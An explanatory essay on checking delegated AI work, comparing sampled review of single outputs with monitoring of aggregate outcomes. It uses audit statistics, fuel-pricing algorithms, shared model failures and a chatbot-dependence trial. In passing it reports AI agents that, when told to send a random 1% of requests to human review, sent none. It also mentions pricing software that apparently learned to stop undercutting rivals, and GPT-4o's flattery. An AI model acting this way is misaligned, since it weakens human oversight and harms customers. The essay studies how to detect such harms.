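# Monitoring the Aggregate Outcomes of AI Work Alongside Review of Individual Outputs

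## Two ways to check delegated work

Organisations now delegate much routine work to AI systems, from answering customers to writing code. They still need to check its quality, and there are broadly two ways to do so. In per-item review, a person or a program judges outputs one at a time, usually from a sample. In outcome monitoring, the organisation tracks the combined real-world results of many outputs after they go into use. Because the two methods use different evidence, each can miss faults that the other catches.

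The choice between the two methods matters when the volume of work is large. The payments company Klarna put an AI agent on its customer-service chats in early 2024. According to the news site OODA Loop, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said about a year later that the agent was handling some 1.3 million errands a month, the work of about 800 people. If a reviewer needed two minutes to read and judge each one, checking them all would take about 43,000 hours a month, or roughly 270 full-time reviewers, a third of the labour that the agent replaced. Checking a 1% sample would take three reviewers.

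Software teams face the same problem. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's code output per engineer grew 200% in a year and that review became a bottleneck. Only 16% of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) used to get substantive review comments. That share rose to 54% after the company began running an AI reviewer on nearly every pull request, though a human still gives the approval. The source is a product announcement, and the share of pull requests with comments measures reviewing activity, not the bugs that reach users. Still, the result suggests that a program can review changes people have no time to read. People can check only some of the program's verdicts, however, so they now have to sample those.

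### How reviewers choose what to read

The rule for drawing the sample determines what reviewers can learn from it. In a random sample, every output has the same chance of selection. If reviewers find 130 faulty replies among a random 13,000, they can estimate that about 1% of all 1.3 million replies are faulty, with a margin of error that follows from the sample size. But they spend nearly all their time on replies with nothing wrong. The selection also has to come from a real random number generator, not from an AI agent asked to choose at random. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) reports that agents told to send about 1% of requests to human review at random picked none when the requests carried no identifier, and otherwise followed patterns in the identifiers.

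Risk-weighted sampling favours outputs that look wrong, for instance because the model's confidence was low or a classifier flagged the text. Value-weighted sampling favours outputs with a lot at stake. Financial auditors have a well-developed version of it. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the sampling standard from the Irish audit regulator IAASA, lets auditors treat each unit of money as the thing they sample, so that an invoice for €10,000 is a hundred times as likely to be selected as one for €100. Its example is an account in which 20% of the items hold 90% of the value. Sampling that account by value would make the average item in that 20% 36 times as likely to be selected as the average item in the rest.

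The auditor may then decide that the remaining 10% of the value is immaterial and leave it unchecked. In a ledger that is often a reasonable risk, because an asset can't be overstated by more than its recorded amount. But a chatbot's reply has no recorded amount that limits the harm it can do, and any "value" an organisation assigns to it is an estimate.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, measured what remains when the review budget runs out. They used a benchmark of 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong, and the budget covered 144 of the 720 (20%).

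- Random review left 80% of the wrong answers unread.
- Ranking by risk left 60.5%, which is close to the best possible result, since 144 reviews can reach at most 40% of 360 wrong answers.
- A third ranking multiplied risk by the ease of fixing the error and by its likely impact. It left 60.0% unread, and it did better on repairs: 71.6% of the wrong answers stayed uncorrected, against 88.1% under the risk ranking.

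However, that third ranking reached 93% of the answers with an altered number but none of the 60 that distorted the scope of a claim. Scope distortions are hard to repair from the evidence at hand, so they scored low and fell below the cutoff. Park and colleagues planted the errors themselves, made half of all answers wrong, and used no human reviewers, so the percentages will not carry over to a live service. The mechanism should carry over, since anything that lowers an output's rank also makes reviewers less likely to check it. A reply that looks ordinary and involves little money sits near the bottom of both risk-weighted and value-weighted queues.

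*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) points out that AI errors are correlated across cases. If people review only selected parts of an AI's assessments, the same failure can therefore get through repeatedly, and this risk grows as the review budget shrinks. The paper's main remedy is to give a random fraction of cases a full human review.

Weighted sampling can still describe the whole population if every output has some known chance of selection. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) gives an example from race-blind charging, in which prosecutors decide on charges without seeing a suspect's race. To check the redactions, the researchers sampled 103 of 4,879 documents, selecting short ones with a probability of about 3.8% and long ones with a probability of about 0.7%. They then used these probabilities to correct for the imbalance. In the simplest such correction, each short document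 in the sample stands for about 26 documents and each long one for about 140. This makes the estimate more variable, because a single fault in a long document counts about 140 times. Sampling with a hard cutoff can't be corrected, because outputs below the cutoff have no chance of selection.

### Outputs, statistics about outputs, and outcomes

Statistics about outputs are easily confused with statistics about results. When a customer writes to Klarna about a returned purchase and a payment that is falling due, the single output is the agent's reply, and a reviewer can check whether it states the returns policy correctly. Aggregate output statistics summarise many such conversations without tracking what happens to the customers afterwards. One example is average conversation length, which Fortune (2024) reported had fallen from 11 minutes to two at Klarna. The downstream outcome is whether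 the customer's problem was resolved. Klarna also had a figure related to this outcome, a 25% drop in repeat inquiries.

Both figures come from Klarna itself, and the one for repeat inquiries is more useful than the one for conversation length. A two-minute conversation can mean that the problem was solved quickly or that the customer gave up, and more data on conversation length won't help tell which. Repeat inquiries are a better measure because a customer with an unsolved problem has a reason to write again. But they miss customers who give up, as well as any who may pay a fee they never owed and not find out. To measure the outcome more directly, Klarna would have to follow the payment and check whether the refund arrived or the fee stood.

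### Low stakes

In much of the work that reviewers skip, a single mistake hardly matters. In 2021 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), defined a low-stakes situation as one where "we care very little about any small number of decisions" and only the system's average behaviour over long periods matters. "Long" here means much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system, a delay that also appears in his formal bound on the damage. In the same sense, an output is low-stakes when its own consequences are small and only the combined effect of many such outputs can do serious harm. Because stakes depend on the situation, the same model can make both low-stakes mistakes, such as a wrong answer about a €5 fee, and high-stakes ones, such as a wrong instruction to transfer a company's cash reserves.

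Christiano wanted to isolate an easier part of the alignment problem. If no handful of decisions can do much damage, developers can let the system make mistakes for a while, keep collecting data, and train the mistakes away before the harm adds up. Without usable evidence of which decisions were bad, the mistakes continue, and in an ordinary organisation that evidence has to come from review or monitoring.

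Some invented numbers show how this can happen with nobody being careless. Say the agent gives a wrong answer that costs the customer €2, and does so in 5% of 1.3 million errands. Customers lose €130,000 a month. Yet the expected loss per conversation is ten cents, which is less than two minutes of a reviewer's time costs. An organisation that weighs each review against the harm in that one conversation will never read any of them. (A small random sample would turn up the fault quickly, provided that reviewers recognise the answer as wrong.)

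Christiano thought that low-stakes settings could still be unsafe. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change would have to come in small steps, spread over thousands of days. Even there, he wrote, the situation can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", each of which humans cannot understand. When reviewers miss a harm because they never open the outputs, an organisation can hire more reviewers or sample better, but more reading will not help if they open the outputs and see nothing wrong. The harm may then show only in the results, and it may show late, because Christiano noted that for some decisions, feedback on which choice was best takes years to arrive.

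### Precedents in factories and audits

Manufacturers had this problem long before AI. One solution is acceptance sampling, in which inspectors test a random sample from a lot and accept or reject the whole lot based on the result. The statisticians Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised the method, and the US military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. Testing a bullet destroys it, so testing every bullet would leave none to use. NIST cautions that the method is meant for deciding whether to accept a lot, not for estimating its quality.

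Process control checks the production line by comparing what is happening today with what happened previously, to make sure that the process has not degraded (Prins, *NIST/SEMATECH Engineering Statistics Handbook Chapter 6*). The classic tool is the control chart, which tracks a running statistic and raises an alarm when it crosses a limit. *Acceptance Sampling*, part of a standard textbook on quality control, holds that sampling lots is no substitute for monitoring the process.

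The parallel with AI work is less close than it seems, though. A factory's control chart typically plots a property of the product, such as the diameter of a shaft, which is an aggregate output statistic. A downstream outcome would be something like warranty claims.

Auditing is a closer match and offers some data. In tests of details, auditors examine individual items such as invoices and reconciliations. In analytical procedures, they examine totals by comparing this year's balances with last year's, predicting a balance from outside data, or checking whether related accounts have moved together. Auditors also address the low-stakes problem. IAASA explains that they set a "tolerable misstatement" for each test because errors that are immaterial one by one may together make the accounts materially wrong.

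Several studies have counted how many errors each audit procedure was the first to find. Messier (1982), in *Discussant's Response to Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors*, concluded from an early count by Hylas and Ashton that analytical review appeared to be as effective as tests of details and was probably cheaper. But he noted that the study had no information on the clients' internal controls, so the auditors might have known from earlier years where to look. He also warned that, although only 4% of the errors were intentional, traditional procedures may fail to find figures that a client has manipulated strategically.

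Two decades later, the balance looked different. In *Auditor Detected Misstatements and the Effect of Information Technology* (2003), Austen, Eilifsen and Messier collected data from 58 audits by six Norwegian firms and compared them with a 1989 study by Wright and Ashton.

| Procedure that first identified the misstatement | Audits of 1984–85 (Wright and Ashton) | Audits of 1997 (Norway) |
|---|---|---|
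| Asking the client's staff | 13.3% | 14.2% |
| Analytical procedures | 15.5% | 7.8% |
| Expectations from the prior year | 21.5% | 6.9% |
| *All attention-directing procedures* | 50.3% | 28.9% |
| *All tests of details* | 47.5% | 61.9% |
| Other procedures | 2.2% | 9.1% |

Attention-directing procedures look for something unusual, which auditors then investigate in more detail. Their share of the finds fell from half to under a third. Austen and colleagues think auditors had come to consider detailed testing more effective or efficient than relying on clients' computer controls. If so, the shares partly reflect how much of each procedure auditors chose to do. The category also covers more than checks on totals. It includes asking staff questions, and analytical procedures alone account for only 7.8% of the later finds.

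The counts are even weaker evidence about low-stakes errors. The Norwegian firms gave details of only the five largest misstatements in each audit, which leaves out most of the small ones that might add up. The table also can't include errors that every procedure missed. Caster, Massey and Wright note in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* that the whole literature rests on the assumption that the errors auditors detect accurately reflect the errors that exist.

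Auditors can use both methods together. They use an odd total to decide where to look, then open the invoices to find out why it is odd. Under the Irish standard, they may also draw a smaller sample when they rely more on analytical procedures directed at the same question. To make a similar trade-off with AI work, an organisation needs to know whether review or outcome monitoring would bring a given fault, of a given size and in a given stream of outputs, to anyone's attention. It also needs to know how many people the fault would have harmed by then and how much the checking would cost.

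## Harms that no single output shows

Per-item review misses some harms no matter how many outputs people read. A perfect reader would check every output one at a time, have all the facts needed to judge it, and never make a mistake. A harm is invisible in principle if even this reader would approve every output. This can happen when the harm lies in how outputs relate to one another or in their effect on a person over time.

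Other harms appear in each output as a flaw small enough for a busy reviewer to let pass, though a perfect reader would flag it. The flattery in some replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o model in 2025 is an example.

### Prices that rise when rivals use algorithms

Petrol stations in Germany must report every price change to a public office within a minute, and drivers can compare the prices on apps. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. It uses costs, sales and rivals' prices to set a new price, and its developers say most stations let it run without human intervention. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how the software affected margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

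Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones do. According to a summary with the same title (Clark and Ershov, 2023), they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017. Well-run stations may be more likely to adopt, which would distort a simple comparison, so the study used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that head office was supporting the software.

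The results depended on who else was using it:

- Adopting stations raised their margins by roughly 15% on average.
- Stations with no competitor in their postcode saw no significant change.
- In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%.

The 2020 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues, which covers 16,027 stations, suggests how this came about. Where both stations in a two-station market used the software, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but not more likely to follow a price rise. A station that cuts its price then wins few customers, so cutting is no longer profitable. Margins began to climb only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which fits the idea that the algorithms gradually learned not to compete. The draft estimates that prices in these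 markets rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The draft used three habits instead of four, counted about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated that margins rose by an average of 9%. One software firm told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany, although a trade magazine had described it as available there. The pattern across markets is better supported because it appears in both versions. If the software only helped stations to forecast demand, stations without competitors should have gained too.

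Even a perfect reader could not detect the harm from just one of these prices, say €1.40 a litre. The price covers the station's costs, and the station across the road charges about the same. A reader who knew the wholesale price could work out the margin, which on the draft's figures rose from about 8.4 to 11.6 cents a litre. But 11.6 cents is excessive only compared with what the station would have charged if its rival had kept undercutting it, and no single price contains that information. Seeing both stations' prices in sequence would help, though competitive stations also match their rivals' cuts.

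Outcome monitoring by the station wouldn't necessarily help, because the owner would see higher margins and consider the software a success. Clark and Ershov note that their estimate is in line with the profit gains that developers claim. Customers pay for those gains, so someone has to track the outcome on their behalf. Clark and Ershov also suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before use and flag any that punish price cuts. This review would examine how an algorithm responds across many situations instead of judging one price.

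### People whom every system fails

Clark and Ershov could not tell whether competing stations had bought the same software. This matters because similar systems can also make the same mistakes. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies choosing among ten excellent job candidates. If each company wrongly rejects two candidates, its error rate is 20% whichever two it rejects. But if all three reject the same two people, those two get no offers, whereas everyone gets an offer if each company rejects a different pair.

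Toups and colleagues use a failure matrix to tell these situations apart. It has a row for each person and a column for each system, and each entry is 1 if the system's output for that person was wrong and 0 if it was right. The average of a column is that system's error rate. A row of 1s is a systemic failure, meaning every system failed that person.

Toups and colleagues filled in the matrix with data from HAPI, an audit that ran commercial AI systems on the same eleven datasets each year from 2020 to 2022. The systems came from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and the audit compared three of them on each task. As a baseline, the researchers calculated how often all three would fail if their errors were independent, by multiplying the three error rates. The table applies this calculation to one dataset from each task.

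| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | Expected share failed by all three | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Recognising emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Judging the sentiment of texts (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

The observed share exceeded the baseline in all eleven datasets. It was often about half the error rate of the best system. So when the best system failed on an example, trying the other two helped only about half the time.

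Improving a single system did little for these cases. From 2020 to 2021, the error rate of Amazon's system on the sentiment dataset fell by 2.5%. The system corrected its errors on 78 texts that all three systems had got wrong, but made new errors on 78 texts that the other two were already getting wrong. Across all the improvements in the audit, examples that every other system failed made up 27% of the possible gains but only 10% of the actual ones. A company that tracked only its own error rate would have seen steady progress and missed these shared failures.

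Systems may fail on the same examples because those examples are hard. Toups and colleagues tested this with face images that ten people had labelled, and found more systemic failures where the labellers disagreed. But all three systems also failed on some images that nearly all the labellers found clear. Difficulty could explain the whole pattern only if about a quarter of the examples were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average. Shared training data or components could also contribute, but the companies disclose too little about their systems to test that.

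People can share errors too. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' successes and failures overlapped even more than those of two AI models. But the models failed together 8.2% more often than the baseline for the darkest skin tones and 1.5% less often for the lightest. The doctors' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin tone.

The perfect reader would catch every one of these mistakes, since a misheard command is wrong whether or not other systems mishear it too. But the reader can't tell from one company's outputs that every other company's system fails the same person too. To find that out, companies would have to pool their verdicts on the same cases, though they wouldn't need data on what later happened to people. Toups and colleagues point out that no single company has a reason to do this alone. Their evidence is also limited because the rows in HAPI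 are test recordings, images and texts. These show that errors overlap, but not how many real customers tried several systems and found none that worked.

*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) presents a model in which firms set a price for each customer, and consumers do worse as the firms' algorithms become more correlated. When customers are more sensitive to price, firms have more reason to accept less accurate predictions in exchange for better coordination, so a company might not want to fix the errors it shares with a rival. The paper uses theory and a stylised test with two firms to show that this incentive can exist, but it doesn't measure how often companies act on it.

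### Effects that build up in one person

Harm can also build up as one person uses the same system many times. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive ("problematic") use.

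On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day did worse on all four measures. The coefficients on daily use were small, at 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale of 1 to 4) and 0.10 for dependence (on a scale of 1 to 5). But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may partly be a sign of loneliness rather than its cause.

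The trial allows an unusually direct comparison of reply quality with user outcomes. Fang and colleagues used AI classifiers to score each reply for helpful and harmful social behaviour. Text scored best, with about 47% of its replies rated empathetic, against 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. Text replies also reminded people of the value of human contact more often, and they ignored a user's boundaries in only 3% of cases, against 14% for the engaging voice. A reviewer using these scores would have picked text as the safest version. Yet for the same amount of daily use, people in the text group ended up lonelier, more dependent and more prone to problematic use than people in either voice group.

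One possible explanation is that text encouraged people to reveal more about themselves, and the chatbot revealed more in return. Each warm reply may be good on its own, but a month of them makes some people rely on the chatbot. The comparison is weaker than a plain randomised result, though. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so comparing people with equal use creates groups that randomisation no longer balances. The ranking also changed among heavy users, for whom the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text.

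Among heavy users, dependence rose more steeply for those assigned non-personal topics than for those who could choose freely. One of the assigned prompts was about how historical events shaped modern technology. A perfect reviewer could check the reply, find no factual errors, and still have no way to tell from it that the user was coming to depend on the chatbot.

Such harm is easier to see in one user's full history. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report that also analysed real ChatGPT use, found that most sampled users had fairly neutral or task-oriented conversations, while a small group of heavy users often had emotional ones. In both the platform data and the trial, the heaviest users, such as the top tenth, tended to show signs of emotional dependence and report less socialising. An average over all users can hide worse outcomes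 in this group. If nine users in ten became 0.05 points less lonely and the tenth became 0.4 points lonelier, average loneliness would still fall by 0.005 points.

### Works that become more alike

AI help can improve each piece of writing while making the collection less varied. Suppose 100 applicants use the same assistant to polish their cover letters. Every letter may get clearer, and a reviewer who reads them one by one would approve the changes. But if the assistant steers all of them towards the same opening and the same strengths, an employer learns less about the applicants.

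Similarity is a property of pairs of letters, so the perfect reader, who judges each letter alone, cannot see it. Someone who can compare letters can detect this harm, though it is faint. A program can score the similarity of each of the 4,950 pairs that 100 letters form, then compare the average with that of letters written without AI. This average is an aggregate output statistic, so it can reveal the lost variety without any data on who got the job.

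The style that writing converges on also matters. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (Cha, 2026) cites work by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) on how AI suggestions make writing more alike, more Western in style and less culturally distinctive. A suggestion that sounds natural to one writer may replace another's usual way of putting things. A reviewer looking at a single edited sentence is unlikely to notice this unless they have the writer's original and know the conventions behind it.

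### Auditing at the level of the user

Cha's own argument is about chatbots and writing assistants that adapt to each user. She objects that auditors usually test these systems without memory of a user, even though the replies depend on it. Auditors also tend to define harm for broad groups, such as a race or a gender, although two members of a group can take the same reply very differently. And they treat harm as fixed over time. In Cha's example, a person likes food recommendations based on their culture, then learns more about stereotyping and comes to find the recommendations reductive.

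The objection to group definitions applies to population averages as well as to single outputs. Splitting the average into smaller groups helps only up to a point, since ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, many with too few users to measure. Cha also rejects simply having systems learn what bothers each person. Users whose views differ from the system's defaults would have to correct it more often and disclose more about themselves before it stopped offending them.

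Instead, she wants users to be able to flag a harmful moment during a conversation, explain it if they wish, and have the flag change later replies. Users could also share the work by adopting, editing or rejecting descriptions of harm that others have written. Cha acknowledges that people may not trust a large company with such reports and that the company could ignore the reports. She also accepts that changing and conflicting views of harm are hard to measure.

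Cha presents no new data, but the chatbot trial supports part of her case. Heavy users had worse results even though average loneliness fell slightly, and good scores for single replies did not predict good results for users. An auditor who kept only reply scores and overall averages would have missed both facts.

However, her remedy covers fewer harms than her criticism. Cha limits the paper to harms that users can recognise and report as having upset them. A driver who pays an extra €2 for petrol has no reason to flag the price. An applicant rejected by three companies can report the rejections, but can't tell whether the companies' systems share a fault. Even in the chatbot trial, participants only answered standard questions about their lives, and the researchers looked for any link between ChatGPT and loneliness.

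That connection is also hard to establish from one user's history. Someone who becomes lonelier over a month of chatbot use might have become lonelier anyway, and telling the difference requires a comparison with other people. Cha's argument is therefore stronger against averages than against population data. An organisation can record each user's results over time and then check how many people got clearly worse, how the most active tenth of users fared, and whether the same people keep having problems. User flags could help it decide which results to record, especially those it would not have thought to ask about.

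## How small a harm each method can detect

Two short formulas give a rough estimate of the smallest fault that review and outcome monitoring can each detect. The chance that review catches a fault depends on how common the fault is and how often reviewers recognise it. The chance that outcome monitoring detects it depends on how many people the fault harms compared with how many would have had a bad result anyway.

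### What a random sample catches

Suppose a share h of all outputs is harmful, and a reviewer who reads a harmful output recognises it with probability s (the reviewer's sensitivity). One randomly chosen output then leads to a catch with probability hs, because it has to be harmful and the reviewer has to notice. If reviewers read m outputs, the chance of at least one catch is

1 − (1 − hs)ᵐ

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one harmful output, reviewers need to read about 3/(hs) outputs, where h is the share of outputs that are harmful and s is the chance that a reviewer recognises a harmful one. If one output in a thousand has a fault, they need to read about 3,000 outputs if they always recognise it, and 15,000 if they recognise it a fifth of the time. If they never recognise it, they won't catch it however much they read. The required number doesn't depend on the total number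 of outputs, so reading 3,000 works as well for a service with a hundred million requests as for one with a million, provided the harmful share is the same.

The formula assumes that each reading is an independent chance to notice the fault, which is often too optimistic. For example, if one reviewer in five knows the refund rules well enough to spot the fault every time and the other four never spot it, average sensitivity is still 0.2. But if a single reviewer does all the reading, the chance of catching the fault can't exceed 20%, even after 15,000 outputs. More readings also don't help if an AI reviewer consistently misses the fault.

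### What a comparison of outcomes shows

To use outcome data, an organisation needs something to compare them with. In the simplest case, it sends n requests at random to an old version of its system and n to a new one, then compares the shares that ended badly. Let p be the baseline. Even if the versions are equally good, the two shares will differ by chance, typically by about √(2p(1 − p)/n), which is the standard error of the difference. The smallest excess rate that the comparison can find with 80% power at the 5% level is about

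2.8 · √(2p(1 − p)/n)

The 5% level means the test gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons between equally good versions. To keep false alarms that rare, only differences of at least 1.96 standard errors count as detections. A power of 80% means the test detects a real effect of the stated size in 80% of comparisons. For that, the effect must exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, which brings the total to 2.8 standard errors.

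If two versions of a support assistant each handle 1,000,000 requests, and about 2% end badly for ordinary reasons, each version will have about 20,000 bad outcomes. A fault in the new version that adds 0.1 percentage points would cause 1,000 more. The standard error of the difference is about 0.02 points, or 200 outcomes, so the excess is about 5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million comparisons.

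Suppose each of those 1,000 bad outcomes comes from one faulty reply, and reviewers recognise a fifth of such replies. If they read 500 replies at random, they have about a 10% chance of catching at least one. At two minutes per reply, this takes 17 hours, and reading enough replies for a 95% chance would take 500 hours. Reviewers would also have to realise that the fault was new, because around ten of the 500 requests would have ended badly without it.

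The comparison shows that the new version caused about 1,000 of the 21,000 bad outcomes, but not which ones or why. Review has an advantage here, because one faulty reply could show engineers the cause. The comparison also needs a recorded outcome for every request and a random split between versions. If the organisation compared this month with last month instead, ordinary drift in the baseline could easily hide a change of 0.1 points or be mistaken for one.

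### Rare and severe harms

The result reverses when the harms are few and serious. Suppose the new version sends ten customers to a fraudulent payment page, where they lose their savings, and otherwise works as well as the old one. The total rises from 20,000 bad outcomes to 20,010, an increase of a twentieth of a standard error, which is too small to detect. Random review would be unlikely to catch the harm either. Even if reviewers recognise every such reply, they have only a 0.5% chance of finding one when they read 500 replies.

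Targeted review may find them. Say a filter flags 500 conversations in which the assistant gave a link to an outside website, and five of the ten cases are among them. If reviewers read all 500 and have an 80% chance of recognising each case, the chance that they miss all five is about one in 3,000. Review works here because the filter raises the share of harmful conversations from 0.001% to 1%. The filter works only because somebody thought to look for outside links, and it leaves the other five cases unread.

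The organisation could also find the harm in outcome data by counting lost savings separately from the 20,000 ordinary complaints, which would otherwise hide ten such cases. If ten customers lost their savings under the new version and none under the old, a split that lopsided would happen by chance only about once in 500 times. The formula above does not work for such small counts, but the probability is the same as that of ten coin tosses all landing on the same side.

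With a million requests per version and a 2% baseline, the smallest detectable excess is about 550 people. If the organisation defines the bad outcome narrowly enough to lower the baseline to 0.02%, the smallest detectable excess falls to about 56. The narrower definition helps only if it still covers the harm that the fault causes.

### More data, more people harmed

With more requests, a comparison can detect a lower rate of harm, but that rate applies to more people. Multiplying the formula by n gives the smallest number of harmed people the comparison can detect, 2.8 · √(2p(1 − p)n), which grows with the square root of n. The table assumes the 2% baseline and reviewers who recognise a fifth of faulty replies.

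| Requests per version | Smallest detectable excess rate | Number of people | Random readings for a 95% chance of one catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.55 points | 55 | 2,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.055 points | 550 | 27,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0055 points | 5,500 | 270,000 |

A company that compares totals between versions, with a hundred million requests per version, has about a two-in-three chance of missing a fault that harms 3,000 people.

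For a fixed number of victims, higher volume weakens both aggregate monitoring and random review, but it weakens random review more. A thousand extra bad outcomes equal 5 standard errors among a million requests and half a standard error among a hundred million, a tenfold drop. The chance of catching any of them in 500 random readings falls a hundredfold, from about 10% to 0.1%.

### Harm to a subgroup

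As with the heaviest chatbot users, a total can hide a large harm to a small group. Suppose the support assistant's fault affects only replies in Portuguese, which make up 1% of requests, and raises the rate of bad outcomes there from 2% to 3%. Among the 10,000 Portuguese requests per version, the 100 more bad outcomes are a difference of about 5 standard errors. Among all one million requests per version, the same 100 are only half a standard error. In general, if the fault affects only a share f of requests, the difference measured in standard errors is about 1/√f times as large in that subgroup as in the total, or ten times when f is 1%.

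*The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found this sort of dilution in LinkedIn job postings. It estimated that an AI model had written or substantially changed 3–4% of the text across all postings. Among firms founded after 2015 that posted no more than two vacancies a year, the figure reached 14.1%. Larger firms dominated the overall figure because they post many more vacancies.

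Checking more subgroups raises the risk of false alarms, though. An organisation that tests 50 equally large groups at the 5% level has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 groups, for which it should expect about 51 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 50 groups, this raises the multiplier in the formula from 2.8 to about 4.1.

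Testing each group separately can still be worthwhile. With a million requests per version, each of the 50 groups has 20,000. After the correction for multiple tests, a test can detect about 116 extra bad outcomes in one group, while a test of the total needs about 550. Testing the total works better if the harm is spread evenly over all 50 groups, so it makes sense to do both. Repeated tests of the same total over time also add false alarms and need their own correction.

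The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the tests tend to raise false alarms on the same cases. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) trained 23 detectors, each on abstracts that a different AI model had rewritten, and set each to wrongly flag 1% of human-written abstracts. If these errors were independent, 20.6% of human-written abstracts would be flagged by at least one detector. Only 11.9% were, because the detectors often flagged the same ones. Recalibrating the 23 detectors as a single screen cut false flags to about 1%, but the screen then missed one in six rewrites by the newest model, up from about one in 70.

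### Cases that are not independent

Overlap between cases makes a large dataset less informative than it looks. The formula for outcomes counts every request as separate evidence, but requests from the same customer or about the same product tend to go well or badly together.

Suppose each version of the support assistant serves 1,000 business clients, and each client sends 1,000 requests. Outcomes within a client are slightly correlated (ρ = 0.01), so if one request ends badly, the chance that another from the same client does too rises from 2% to about 3%. The effective number of requests is n/(1 + (c − 1)ρ), where n is the actual number of requests and c is the number per client. The correlation reduces this number from a million to about 91,000. The fault that harmed 1,000 people now produces a difference of 1.5 standard errors instead of 5, and the smallest detectable excess rises from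 550 people to about 1,800.

The remedy is to split each client's requests between the two versions. Differences between clients then affect both versions about equally and largely cancel out. If each client has to stay on one version, the organisation needs more clients, since more requests from the same ones add little information.

Related cases may also explain some odd results for US states. Liang and colleagues estimated AI assistance in consumer complaints about financial companies at 29.2% in Arkansas and 2.6% in West Virginia, compared with 17.4% in California and 16.6% in New York. They caution that the extremes may reflect noise in smaller samples, but Arkansas had 7,376 complaints. If these were independent yes-or-no cases, the standard error would be about half a percentage point, far too small to explain the gap. The estimates are noisier than a simple count, but a few people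 or firms filing many complaints from one template could also produce such a result.

### Measuring what nobody can recognise

Researchers can pool many cases to measure something they can't reliably identify in any one of them. The job-posting estimates come from a method of this type, first used on peer reviews, the reports in which researchers judge one another's papers. The method measures aggregate output statistics, not outcomes, but like outcome monitoring, it becomes more precise with more cases.

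As a simplified example, suppose an adjective appears in one of every 1,000 sentences that people write and in 20 of every 1,000 that an AI model writes. In a mix of 9,000 human sentences and 1,000 AI ones, it will appear in about 9 of the human sentences and 20 of the AI ones. A reader who flags all 29 finds only 2% of the AI sentences, and nearly a third of the flags are wrong. But the total count still gives an estimate of the AI share. If all 10,000 sentences were human, the count would be about 10, and each percentage point of AI text adds 1.9. A count of 29 therefore suggests a share of 10%, with a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. With a million sentences, the standard error would be 0.28 points, although each sentence would be as hard to judge as before.

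Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, used all non-technical adjectives in this way. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected reviews written before ChatGPT and had an AI model write reviews of the same kind of papers.
2. For each adjective, they measured how often it occurs in human and in AI sentences. This gives the probability that a person (P) or an AI model (Q) would produce the adjectives in a given sentence.
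3. They treated a new set of reviews as a mixture, (1 − α)P + αQ, where α is the share of AI text.
4. They chose the value of α that makes the observed sentences most probable.

At no point does the method decide whether a particular sentence came from an AI model.

To test the method, the researchers mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions. For the machine-learning conference ICLR, the method estimated an AI share of 1.6% when the true share was zero, 10.5% when it was 10%, and 23.3% when it was 25%. Across three conferences, the error never exceeded 2.4 percentage points. The best detector that classified single texts had errors of up to 11.2 points when the researchers used its classifications to estimate the share. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) reports that three other such detectors gave almost the same estimate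 whatever the true share was.

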